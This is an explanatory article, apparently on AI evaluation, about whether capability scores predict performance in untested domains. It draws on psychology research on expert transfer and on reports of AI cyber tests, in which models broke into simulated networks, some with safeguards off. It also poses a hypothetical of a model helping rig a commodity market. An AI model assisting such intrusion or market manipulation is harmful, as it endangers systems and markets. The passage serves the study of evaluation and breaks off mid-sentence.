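# How far measured AI capabilities transfer to unfamiliar problem domains

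## What does it mean for a capability to transfer to a new domain?

Transfer is the effect that learning in one task or domain has on performance in another. A domain is a body of problems that share knowledge, methods and standards of success, such as chess, virology or contract law. Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century, largely because schooling depends on pupils being able to use what they learn in one class, such as algebra, in the next. Transfer now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because companies and governments test AI models in a few domains and then have to judge what those models could do in domains where they haven't been tested.

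Computer security is one of the tested domains. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on a model from the company Anthropic. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI reported stronger results in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. This test used a simulated network with tighter security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

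Suppose a financial regulator reads these results and has to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra could help someone manipulate a commodity market. The regulator has no test of that ability. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, none of which covers market manipulation. Whether the ability to break into a defended network implies the ability to rig a market depends on what the security score measures and how the two abilities are connected.

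Much of the evidence on AI models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Dangerous-capability evaluations, such as AISI's security tests, check whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Interpreting their results requires a threat model, which is an account of how harm would come about, including the abilities that each step requires. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, explains that a capability, however impressive, becomes dangerous only when it weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. The regulator would therefore need to know what stops would-be manipulators today, because a more capable model may matter a great deal if they lack expertise but changes little if they lack money.

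### Three claims about skill in two domains

People who say that skill in domain A carries over to domain B may mean any of the following:

- Training in A improves performance in B.
- Systems that are good at A tend to be good at B.
- This particular system's score in A predicts its score in B.

Only the claim about training is a claim about transfer. It is a causal claim, and the cleanest way to test it is to take two copies of a model, give one extra training in A, and compare both on B. Without that comparison, the claim is hard to verify. For instance, the news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's skill at security came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, not from training on security tasks. That is plausible, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program, but only a comparison model without the extra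 coding practice would show how much the practice contributed.

Testing the claim about systems in general requires scores from many systems in both domains, but no experiment. The usual summary of these scores is the correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one. The coefficient does not show why the scores move together.

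Scores on two tasks can be perfectly correlated even when transfer between the tasks is impossible. Suppose three companies each sell a product that plays chess and reviews contracts, with a separate neural network for each task. The two networks share no data and no parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so nothing that happens in one can affect the other. The companies spend different amounts, and this accounts for all the differences in their scores. Their chess scores are 40, 60 and 80, and their contract scores are 35, 55 and 75, so the correlation between the two is exactly 1.

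A fourth company then enters the market and spends everything on chess. Its product scores 80 at chess, and the pattern among the first three implies a contract score of 75, but the actual score is 5. With only four products, this one case lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.03. It would be easy to miss in a larger market. With thirty ordinary companies, ten at each level of spending, the correlation would still be about 0.75 after the chess specialist joined, and the prediction for the specialist would be just as wrong. Cross-domain prediction, meaning the use of scores in one domain to estimate performance in another, therefore requires both a strong correlation and a system developed in much the same way as the systems behind that correlation.

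Even for an ordinary system the error can be large. If the correlation is 0.8, the typical error of a straight-line prediction is still 60% of what it would be for someone who ignored the score in A and guessed the average every time. (The factor is the square root of 1 − 0.8².)

Transfer can also occur without changing the correlation. If every company gave its contract network the same chess training, and this raised every contract score by ten points, transfer would be real but the correlation would stay the same, because adding a constant to every score does not affect a correlation. Researchers who study human skill take some care to separate correlation from transfer. *Associations of calligraphy practice with executive function and transfer* compares professional calligraphers with beginners, and treats its results as associations, not as evidence that practice improved anyone's thinking.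 People with good attention may be more likely to become calligraphers.

The distinction matters in practice to AI developers. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a common method of comparing a new model with an older one already judged safe enough. For this comparison, the Forum favours benchmarks that correlate strongly with performance in specialised domains, so that developers can ideally make inferences about high-risk domains without testing exhaustively in each. Such inferences use an association among systems to make a prediction about one system. The Forum notes that they can fail, because two models may perform alike on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow domain that matters for risk.

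Other testers examined the regulator's model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in biology, and their results offer a partial check. Someone who had seen only the security results and guessed that the model would outscore human experts in virology would have been right. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator SecureBio, gives the model a score of about 61% on a hard virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Someone who expected as large a leap in biology as in security would have done worse. The model scored about three points above GPT-6 Astra in virology and below it in molecular biology, and SecureBio found no distinct step change. The comparison is imperfect because the leap AISI measured in security was from GPT-5.6 Sol to the two Astra models, whereas SecureBio mainly compares the Astra models with each other. Still, a security score may help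 predict how good a model is in another domain without predicting how much it has improved there.

Real models also differ from the invented products in that a single network handles all the tasks, so what it learns from one task can affect its performance on another. Training usually has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers show the network an enormous amount of text and have it predict each next fragment, adjusting its parameters to make the correct fragment more probable. Text about chess, virology and contract law changes the same parameters, so it is difficult to tell afterwards what any one subject contributed to another.

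In reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks are easier to grade than others. CSIS observes that training disproportionately favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding, and gives this as one reason why AI has moved faster in cybersecurity than in biology. A developer who trains heavily on such tasks is a much milder case of the company that spent everything on chess. Data are needed to establish how closely the scores of actual models rise together, and whether a general factor, meaning a single statistical dimension, accounts for much of the shared variation.

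### Near and far transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to tasks much like the trained one, from far transfer, to tasks that share little with it on the surface. *Cognitive Training*, a critical review of attempts to raise general mental ability, gives the examples of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) and studying algebra to get better at Chinese (far). Most of these attempts have failed to produce far transfer. The University of Delaware's *Definitions of Transfer* notes that transfer can also be negative, when learning in one context undermines performance in another.

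Transfer can be far in several ways at once. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that the long dispute over far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing studies that varied in different ways. They proposed nine dimensions along which a study can vary. Three concern what the learner transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement measured, and how much the learner must remember without a prompt. The other six concern context. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, applies those six to a student who takes a genetics course and then, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the likely eye colour of the relative's baby. The table compares that case with the regulator's.

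| Dimension | Student: from genetics course to family conversation | Model: from capture-the-flag to a commodity market |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Near: genetics both times | Far: software flaws, then prices, storage and trading rules |
| Physical context | Far: classroom, then a family gathering | Far: a closed test network, then live trading systems |
| Temporal context | Near: the same semester | Far: one test run, then weeks of trading |
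| Functional context | Changed: coursework, then a real question | Far: a test with a hidden flag, then real money |
| Social context | Near: one person learns, one person explains | Far: working alone, then among traders who react |
| Modality | Far: written exams, then speech | Fairly near: text commands, then mostly text and figures |

The model's column is a loose adaptation of the human one. Physical context for a person means a room and the people and objects in it, and the nearest equivalent for a model is the set of tools and software it can reach. Temporal context fits even less well. Barnett and Ceci had in mind the delay between learning something and using it, during which people forget. A model's parameters do not fade between sessions, so delay affects it little, except that the world goes on changing after its training data ends. The length of the task does vary, but the human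 taxonomy was not built to capture it. The six dimensions give the regulator a useful checklist of ways in which a market differs from a security test, but they don't measure how much each difference matters. A change of room that throws a student may not affect a model, while a difference too small for a psychologist to record, such as an unfamiliar file format, could stop it altogether.

Nobody has a reliable way to measure the distance between two tasks, even for people. *Transfer* discusses two experiments on whether quizzes help students apply what they have learned. In one, students applied knowledge about bat wings to the design of aeroplane wings. In the other, students failed to transfer what they had learned about one idea to another in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The review's explanation is that the two ideas about evolution were farther apart than the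 two kinds of wing. That may well be true, but few people would have ranked the tasks that way beforehand. If researchers judge distance by whether transfer occurred, the rule that near transfer is easier than far transfer cannot be proved wrong. Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but no tests of the conditions that matter most for many key questions.

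A score also doesn't show where transfer failed. According to *Transfer*, a learner has to recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it accurately and then apply it. Many benchmark questions don't test recognition, because their wording makes clear which field they come from, a cue that a trader doesn't get at work.

### New problems and new domains

"Unfamiliar" is harder to define for a model than for a student, because a teacher knows roughly what a class has covered, while developers train models on much of the written record. Pretraining text is likely to include court judgments on rigged markets, textbooks on futures trading and decades of commodity news, so the regulator's domain is hardly new to the model, even though it is untested. Outsiders can seldom check, because developers rarely publish their training data in full. Even with all the data, they would have to decide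 how closely a passage must resemble a problem before the problem counts as familiar. A vast literature may also leave out knowledge that practitioners seldom write down.

*A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, explains that psychologists tend to take near transfer as a sign that a student has retained the material and far transfer as a sign of conceptual understanding. This inference works fairly well for people but is less reliable for models, because a model that does well on a task that looks remote from anything its developers deliberately taught it may be drawing on text about that very task.

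Test designers can avoid part of the difficulty by using answers that did not exist, or were not public, when the model was trained. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each result was to support a given hypothesis. The model cannot have memorised the answers, though 21 results are too few for a precise score. In security, noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Memorised answers and harder problems may each explain some of that gap, but the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much.

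Both tests pose new problems in a familiar domain. The answers are new, but the knowledge, methods and standard of success stay the same. In a new domain, at least one of those three changes as well. A lawyer who takes on an unusual contract is still working in a familiar domain, but one who takes up virology must learn different facts, work in a different way and accept a different standard for being right. The boundary is blurred, and contract law and tax law could count as one domain or two. Still, a good score on fresh vulnerabilities is evidence that a model can do more than repeat known exploits, though it is much weaker evidence of how well the model would handle commodity markets.

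A test designed for a new domain can also mostly measure skill in the old one. AISI built a simulated attack called Cooling Tower around operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026. The model got stuck in the sections that involved ordinary office computing and never reached the industrial ones, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported the following month that a newer version had completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

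## How well do human experts perform outside their speciality?

Psychologists test how far expert skill extends by changing some feature of a problem and comparing how experts and less experienced people perform. Experts sometimes keep most of their advantage, and sometimes lose it after a change that an outsider would barely notice. The leading explanation for this unevenness began with studies of chess.

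### What chess players remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or fewer, but choose better ones to examine. He also found that a master who sees a position for five seconds can rebuild it almost perfectly.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. From middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master had no advantage.

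Chase and Simon's explanation was that players remember pieces in groups, or chunks. A chunk is a pattern seen so often that it takes up only one place in memory, much as a reader sees a word rather than a row of letters. They supposed that short-term memory holds about five chunks. A master whose chunks contain four or five pieces each can therefore remember 20 or more pieces, whereas someone who has to remember each piece separately can remember about five. Players also learn to associate chunks with responses, so recognising a pattern brings suitable moves to mind. On this account, expertise consists largely of knowing a great many patterns and how to respond to them.

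The master could recall a position well without having seen it before. In a further test with nine positions from master games, he recognised four, always within a second. He recalled 83% of the pieces in those four and 79% in the other five. The unrecognised positions were new to him as wholes but contained familiar parts. The same could be true of AI tests that use fresh material, such as the rebuilt version of ExploitBench, where a new software vulnerability may have familiar components.

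Chase and Simon tested only one player at each level, and each tried to recall only two random middle-game positions, which is thin evidence for a theory. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, gathered 13 such experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest on random positions in all but Chase and Simon's. But the advantage was small. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, recalled about five more pieces from a real position but only one more from a random position. A 400-point difference is about two standard deviations. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found much the same in other fields, including music and programming. Across 28 groups of participants, expertise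 had a correlation of 0.41 with recall of scrambled material, or 0.29 after they allowed for missing studies with weaker results.

Chunking can account for this remaining advantage. A random arrangement will contain a few familiar pairs and trios of pieces, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them. Patterns may not explain everything, though. Lane and Chang found in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience* that players with better conceptual knowledge of the game also remember positions better.

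Only part of this theory could apply to machines. A language model that receives a written chess position has every piece available while it works, so it doesn't need chunks to get around a five-item memory. But it may depend on familiar patterns to respond well, as the theory says chess players do. A recall test provides only indirect evidence of this dependence in players, since they didn't have to find any moves.

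### Familiar solutions and changed rules

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to win and unlimited time to find the shortest. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that most young players learn. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible but left the three-move win intact. A group of weaker players saw only this altered position.

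| Players | Standard deviations above the average rated player | Found the three-move win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | Not needed |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

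The altered position rules out ignorance as an explanation. Every player who missed the three-move win found it once the bishop had moved, so the familiar solution must have got in the way. Psychologists call this an Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set. With the smothered mate available, masters did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. The masters all looked for a shorter solution, typically for eight or nine seconds, before giving up.

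In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Kilov (2026) wrongly cites this research as a case of experts overlooking a solution that less experienced players found. Bilalić and his co-authors also showed the original position to some players below candidate master, and all of them missed the three-move win. Knowing a common pattern did harm the masters, but the strongest players, the grandmasters, were the least susceptible because they knew even more.

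The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other strong players and asked how many people at each level would find the shorter one. These judges guessed 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the actual figures were 18% and 0%. They were predicting the behaviour of people much like themselves. Someone who looks at a task and estimates whether an AI model could do it has less knowledge to base the estimate on.

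The same three researchers tested how far chess skill depends on knowledge of particular openings, the sequences of moves that begin a game. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), experts recalled positions and solved problems from the openings they specialised in and from others. With their own openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger, and they followed fewer possibilities to greater depth. The specialists had similar overall skill, so general ability is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of their skill carried over to other openings. Losing one standard deviation is substantial for a tournament player, but a candidate master who lost that much would still be two standard deviations above the average rated player.

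Changing the rules of a game is a harsher test. In experiments that Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch reviewed in 1992, experts and novices played modified versions of bridge against a computer. Kilov (2021), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, says that experts generally suffered more than novices from any rule change. But Bilalić and colleagues say that experts were troubled more by changes to the game's deep structure and novices by changes to its appearance, and that the experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game.

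An expert can lose more points than a novice and still finish with a higher score. Suppose a rule change lowers an expert's score from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 40 to 35. The expert has lost four times as many points but still scores twice as high. The loss matters for studying how experts adapt, but choosing a bridge partner, or judging what a capable system could do in a new setting, requires the final score.

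Researchers also disagree about what kind of failure this is. Bilalić and his co-authors argue that new rules make a new game, in which a bridge expert is not yet an expert. Kilov defines a domain as the configurations reachable by following an activity's rules, but he allows that a small rule change need not create a new domain. The same scores can therefore show either inflexibility within a domain or limited transfer to a neighbouring one, depending on the definition used.

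Accounting provides a clearer case of experts doing worse than novices. *Expertise as mental set* describes a study in which participants read about a new tax law that disallowed certain standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. This looks like negative transfer, with old habits interfering with the use of a new rule. Such reversals are hard to establish, however. One well-known experiment found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the surface of water in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found that people with more experience of handling liquids were better at it.

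### Medicine

Medical diagnosis is a more practical test than board games. *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) compared physicians whose colleagues regarded them as outstanding diagnosticians with more ordinary ones, and found no general method that set the better doctors apart. Both groups formed a few hypotheses early and then gathered evidence for and against them. A physician's performance depended heavily on the case, and success on one case was a poor guide to success on the next.

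Doctors' performance on one case only weakly predicts their performance on another, which medical educators call case specificity. The correlation between doctors' scores on two cases is often only about 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, using a doctor's score on one case to predict their score on another would produce errors 98% as large as those from guessing the average every time.

The usual explanation is that diagnosis depends on knowledge of the particular disease, which a doctor may have for one case and lack for the next. Measurement noise also lowers the correlation, because on any single case a doctor may happen to ask the right question or overlook a symptom. So does the narrow range of ability, since everyone in these studies has a medical education. If the researchers had included accountants, who would have failed nearly every case, the correlation would have risen sharply.

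Averaging over cases removes much of the difficulty. If the correlation between any two cases is 0.2, a standard formula for the reliability of tests (the Spearman–Brown formula) implies that doctors' average scores on one set of 16 cases would have a correlation of 0.8 with their averages on another such set:

16 × 0.2 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 0.8

Case specificity is therefore compatible with real and lasting differences in overall skill. It is a strong reason not to judge a doctor or an AI model by one or two tasks, but a much weaker reason to doubt an average over hundreds of tasks. Those tasks must still be a fair sample of the ones that matter, so sixteen heart cases can't be used to measure skill in neurology.

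Specialists do struggle outside their speciality. Kilov cites a 2002 study by Rikers and colleagues in which neurologists performed poorly on cardiac cases. Comparing specialists can show what a speciality adds, but researchers would also have to test people without medical training to show how much general medical training contributes. A neurologist who does badly compared with a cardiologist may still do far better than anyone outside medicine. The result is also difficult to apply to machines, because one reason neurologists know less cardiology is that nobody has time to train fully in everything, whereas developers can train a language model on the literature of both fields. The model may still be better in some areas than others, but those differences need not match the divisions between medical specialities.

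Other studies have tested whether specialist work strengthens general skills. Nodine and Krupinski (1998) found that radiologists were no better than other people at searching non-medical pictures, including pages from *Where's Waldo*, the children's books in which readers hunt for one figure in a crowd. A 1960 study found that air-traffic controllers were no better than the general population at keeping track of changing shapes and colours. These experiments count against the idea that years of demanding search or tracking produce a general talent for it. They do not show how a specialist in chest X-rays would manage with brain scans, where knowledge of anatomy and disease would still be useful.

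Surgery seems to offer evidence of much narrower skill. Van Sickle and colleagues (2007) tested surgeons on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery. Neither years in practice nor the number of keyhole operations completed correlated with their scores, and only earlier practice on that simulator predicted success. Kilov takes this as a sign that surgical skill is closely tied to the exact conditions in which surgeons acquire it. But the simulator may be a poor copy of an operation, or years in practice may be a poor measure of a surgeon's ability. Kilov also cites Park and colleagues (2007), who found that simulator scores predicted clinical performance poorly, but a bad simulator would explain that result as well as narrow skill would. To separate these two explanations, researchers could rank surgeons by their patients' results in one operation and see whether the ranking held in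 another. AI evaluators face the same ambiguity when a model does badly on a simulated version of a real task.

### Knowledge that people have but don't use

In all these studies, an expert might fail because they lack the relevant knowledge or because they don't think of it. Gick and Holyoak (1980) separated the two possibilities with a puzzle about a stomach tumour. Strong radiation would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

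Before they attempted the medical problem, participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads to it will explode under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive along different roads at once. The same approach solves the medical problem. Kilov recounts that when the experimenters presented the story as part of a memory task and didn't say it was relevant, only 3 of 15 participants produced the solution, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the analogy. In another experiment without hints, 35% to 43% of participants produced it. When the experimenters told participants to use the story, all of them solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% reached a complete or partial solution in another.

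These percentages are rough because the groups were small and the conditions varied between experiments. Still, a hint made a large difference, which means that most people who failed without one were able to use the story but had not recognised that it applied.

People sometimes fail to adapt a method to a new problem even when they know which earlier problem to use. In Novick and Holyoak (1991), students studied a problem about arranging plants in a garden, which they could solve by finding a least common multiple, and then tried similar problems about marching bands and boxes of cookies. Even when the researchers told them exactly which numbers corresponded, only 50% to 68% succeeded.

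This experimental design transfers to AI more easily than most of the others. An evaluator can give a model the same problem with and without a hint about which body of knowledge applies. If the hint raises the score a lot, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, and a user who supplied the hint could get much better results than the unaided score suggests. If the hint makes little difference, a low score means the model lacks what it needs to solve the problem, and a high score means it had already identified the relevant knowledge.

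### Is expertise brittle?

Kilov argues from findings such as these that human expertise is brittle. He means that skill in one domain rarely helps in another, even a seemingly similar one; that experts adapt badly to changes within their own domain; and that novices sometimes outperform them in new circumstances.

Kilov's explanation is that as competition gets harder, the range of acceptable responses shrinks, and the skills that produce them have to become more specialised. The world champion Magnus Carlsen could beat an amateur with any opening he liked, but against a player of his own strength only a few choices are good enough. Kilov compares general and specialised skills to a pocketknife and a corkscrew. A pocketknife has many uses and can open a bottle, but a corkscrew does it far better and is good for almost nothing else.

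Kilov argues that experts often seem flexible because they have met so many variations that a situation which looks new to an observer is familiar to them. They handle each variation with its own narrow routine, and together these routines look like general understanding. He grants that there are real exceptions, such as physicists' use of one inverse-square law for gravity and electricity, and that some skills, such as reading, generalise widely. He also extends the account to machines, proposing that general AI might be an "archipelago of experts".

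On familiar problems, a large enough collection of routines would produce the same performance as general understanding. Performance should differ on problems that no stored routine fits, so such problems are the natural test of Kilov's view. Several of the studies he relies on go further and remove what makes expert knowledge useful. Randomly placed chess pieces have no strategic meaning, and *Where's Waldo* contains no anatomy. Even an expert who had mastered general principles of chess would have little to apply to a random board. Poor results on such material show that experts lack an all-purpose memory or an all-purpose skill at visual search, but not whether they understand principles that they could apply to a new but meaningful problem.

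In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate at standard tasks, from adaptive experts, who understand why their procedures work and can alter them when conditions change. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) likewise reports that experts differ in how flexibly they approach new situations. If that is right, two people with equal scores on routine problems could differ greatly on unusual ones, and an average over experts would hide this important difference. However, if researchers call people adaptive only after watching them adapt, the label does not explain why they adapted. The distinction becomes useful when some earlier measure, such as the ability to explain a procedure, predicts who will cope with unfamiliar problems.

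The best evidence that experts are flexible comes from studies of how they tackle meaningful problems outside their speciality. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes one by Schraagen, who asked participants to design a study for Coca-Cola's manufacturer on what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola and two rival colas. The participants were psychologists who specialised in the senses, psychologists from other areas, graduate students and undergraduates. The psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as the specialists, and more so than the students. They made sure they understood the problem, chose a type of study and then refined it step by step, imagining how each version would go.

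Yet the outsiders' designs were much worse. They were logical, but many would have failed for practical reasons. Schraagen concluded in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993) that experts keep the form of their reasoning on a new problem, but its content gets worse. The raters were also specialists in the senses, so habits they shared with the insiders may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

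In an earlier study, Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) asked participants to imagine that they ran the Soviet agriculture ministry and had to raise crop production. Like Soviet specialists, political scientists who specialised in other regions analysed the problem at length before proposing a few broad solutions, but they supported their solutions with shorter arguments than the Soviet specialists did. Chemists did no better than undergraduates. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the necessary reasoning skills but lacked the knowledge to use them.

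Schunn and Anderson tried to reduce that problem by choosing a question that needed little background. Participants ran simulated experiments on a computer to investigate why people remember material better when they spread out their practice. Four of the participants were psychologists who studied memory, six were psychologists who did not, and 30 were undergraduates. The psychologists used many general research skills that even bright undergraduates lacked, such as keeping experiments simple and relating the results to the theories under test. Those skills evidently carried over to an unfamiliar topic, but only from one branch of psychology to another. The computer also supplied the six variables that participants could change, so they did not have to make many of the kinds of decisions that Schraagen's outsiders got wrong.

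Kilov is right that experts have much less to offer outside their speciality than their reputation might suggest, but "brittle" oversimplifies how their performance declines. Scientists who moved to a nearby problem kept their way of working but lacked the practical knowledge that makes a plan succeed. If GPT-6.2 Astra resembled them, it would give the regulator's would-be market manipulator an orderly plan that failed on details any trader knows. However, Schraagen's outsiders had not specialised in the senses, while the model's training text probably covers commodity markets at length, so its plan would be most likely to fail on details that traders rarely write down.

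## Can general ability be trained, and why do people's abilities correlate?

If expertise stays close to what people have practised, one way around this limit would be to train general ability, meaning whatever helps a person with many different kinds of task. Teachers once defended Latin and geometry on the grounds that hard subjects strengthened memory and reasoning, much as exercise strengthens a muscle, and so would help pupils with whatever they did later.

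### Shared elements

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested this idea on tasks far more alike than Latin and law. In one experiment, participants practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and took tests of similar skills before and after. In another, participants practised judging the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. All but one improved more on rectangles than on other shapes.

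Judging the areas of two rectangles could be like doing separate tasks, even when the rectangles were almost the same size. One participant's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for a rectangle of 41 square centimetres but only 3.1 for one of 42. In four of the six sets of judgments that Thorndike and Woodworth checked, such jumps were too common to be due to chance.

They concluded that improvement spreads from one task to another only where the two share "identical elements", which could be facts, habits or rules. The one exception in the area experiment had apparently noticed a tendency to guess too low and could correct for it with any shape.

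The theory explains little unless someone lists the elements before seeing the results. Nobody has done this for Latin and clear thinking, but Singley and Anderson did it in 1989 for people learning to use text editors. They wrote out each editor's commands as if-then rules and found that the more rules two editors shared, the more time people saved in learning the second.

### Programmes that aimed at far transfer

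In 1924, Thorndike compared the gains of more than 8,000 American pupils on a reasoning test over a school year. The subjects they took made little difference, and pupils who started with high scores gained the most. Thorndike suspected that Latin owed its reputation to the able pupils who took it. Latin is not always the best preparation even for other languages, since Haag and Stern (2003) found that German university students did better in a beginners' Spanish course if they had learned French at school rather than Latin.

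In the 1980s many educators placed similar hopes in LOGO, a programming language for children. Pea and Kurland (1984) found that pupils who had spent a year learning LOGO were no better than others at planning a round of classroom chores. Klahr and Carver (1988) had more success when they explicitly taught children a method for finding errors in programs. The children could then use it to find errors in written directions, which involve no code but can contain similar errors.

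Later trials of programming lessons look more encouraging. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019) combined 105 studies and found an average far-transfer effect of 0.47 standard deviations between trained and comparison groups, equivalent to about 7 points on an IQ test. However, the effects were smaller when the comparison group also received some kind of lesson, and published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones.

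Chess, music and working-memory training have had the same problem. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. A common exercise is the n-back task, in which a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item shown, for instance, three steps earlier. In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice on such a task raised scores on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. Psychologists had generally thought that fluid intelligence could not be trained.

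*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the experiments on children and young adolescents in three meta-analyses. Chess lessons appeared to raise mathematics scores by 0.38 standard deviations and literacy scores by 0.25, and music training appeared to raise intelligence scores by 0.35. But the effects depended heavily on whether the comparison group carried on as usual (a passive control) or took part in some other activity (an active control).

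| Training and outcome | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, effect on other skills | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music, effect on other skills | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, effect on other skills | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, effect on other memory tasks | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Working-memory training clearly improved performance on other memory tasks. In studies with active control groups, the effects of music and working-memory training on other skills were too small to distinguish from zero.

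Commercial brain-training games have done no better. Owen and colleagues (2010) had more than 11,000 people practise online for six weeks. The participants improved at the exercises, but not at other tests, even closely related ones. *Cognitive Training* reviews several commercial programmes, including Lumosity and BrainHQ, and finds no compelling evidence that any of them improves other cognitive skills or everyday life. In 2016 the company behind Lumosity paid $2 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that its advertising had deceived customers.

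### Why the effects shrink

An active control group is meant to isolate the effect of a programme's content. Children who start chess lessons get a new activity, an enthusiastic teacher and perhaps the idea that chess will make them clever, any of which may make them try harder on the next test. If the control group spends the same hours on something equally novel, such as drama, both groups should get this benefit and it should cancel out.

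But if excitement raised test scores in general, it should have raised scores on memory tasks too. Working-memory training had the same effect on memory tasks with either kind of control group. Studies with active controls may also be more careful in other ways. Au and colleagues (2020) found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of control group across a wide range of mental training. Gobet and Sala object in *Cognitive Training* that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer.

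Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control. A laboratory in Padua reported medium to large benefits from a working-memory programme for older adults, but its control participants often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers compared the same programme with a demanding visual-search task, they found a small improvement on similar tasks and no far transfer.

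Randomisation deals with the separate problem that people who choose a programme differ from those who don't. Testing everyone beforehand shows whether the chess players started ahead, but not whether they were already improving faster, as keen pupils might be. Assigning people at random tends to even out such differences.

In the largest chess trial, Jerrim and colleagues randomly chose which of 100 English primary schools would give chess lessons to a class of nine- and ten-year-olds. A year after the lessons ended, pupils at the chess schools did no better in mathematics, reading or science than pupils at the other schools.

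*Cognitive Training* also reports a 2019 second-order meta-analysis (a meta-analysis of meta-analyses). It covered nearly 22,000 people and included video games and exercise games as well as chess, music and working-memory training. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when the researchers kept only studies with active controls and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. They found no sign that any type of training worked better than the rest.

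The result of exactly zero partly reflects how the researchers chose their estimates. When a correction for publication bias showed no clear effect, they generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero, which pulled the average toward zero. This made little practical difference, since the average with active controls was 0.04, or about half an IQ point, without any correction. The evidence on chess is thin, because only three of the chess studies had active controls.

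### The dispute over music

Music is the most disputed case. In 2020 Sala and Gobet combined 54 studies of music lessons and found an average effect of 0.18, which dropped to about 0.06 with active controls. *Near and far transfer* (Bigand and Tillmann, 2021) reanalysed the same data and made two main criticisms.

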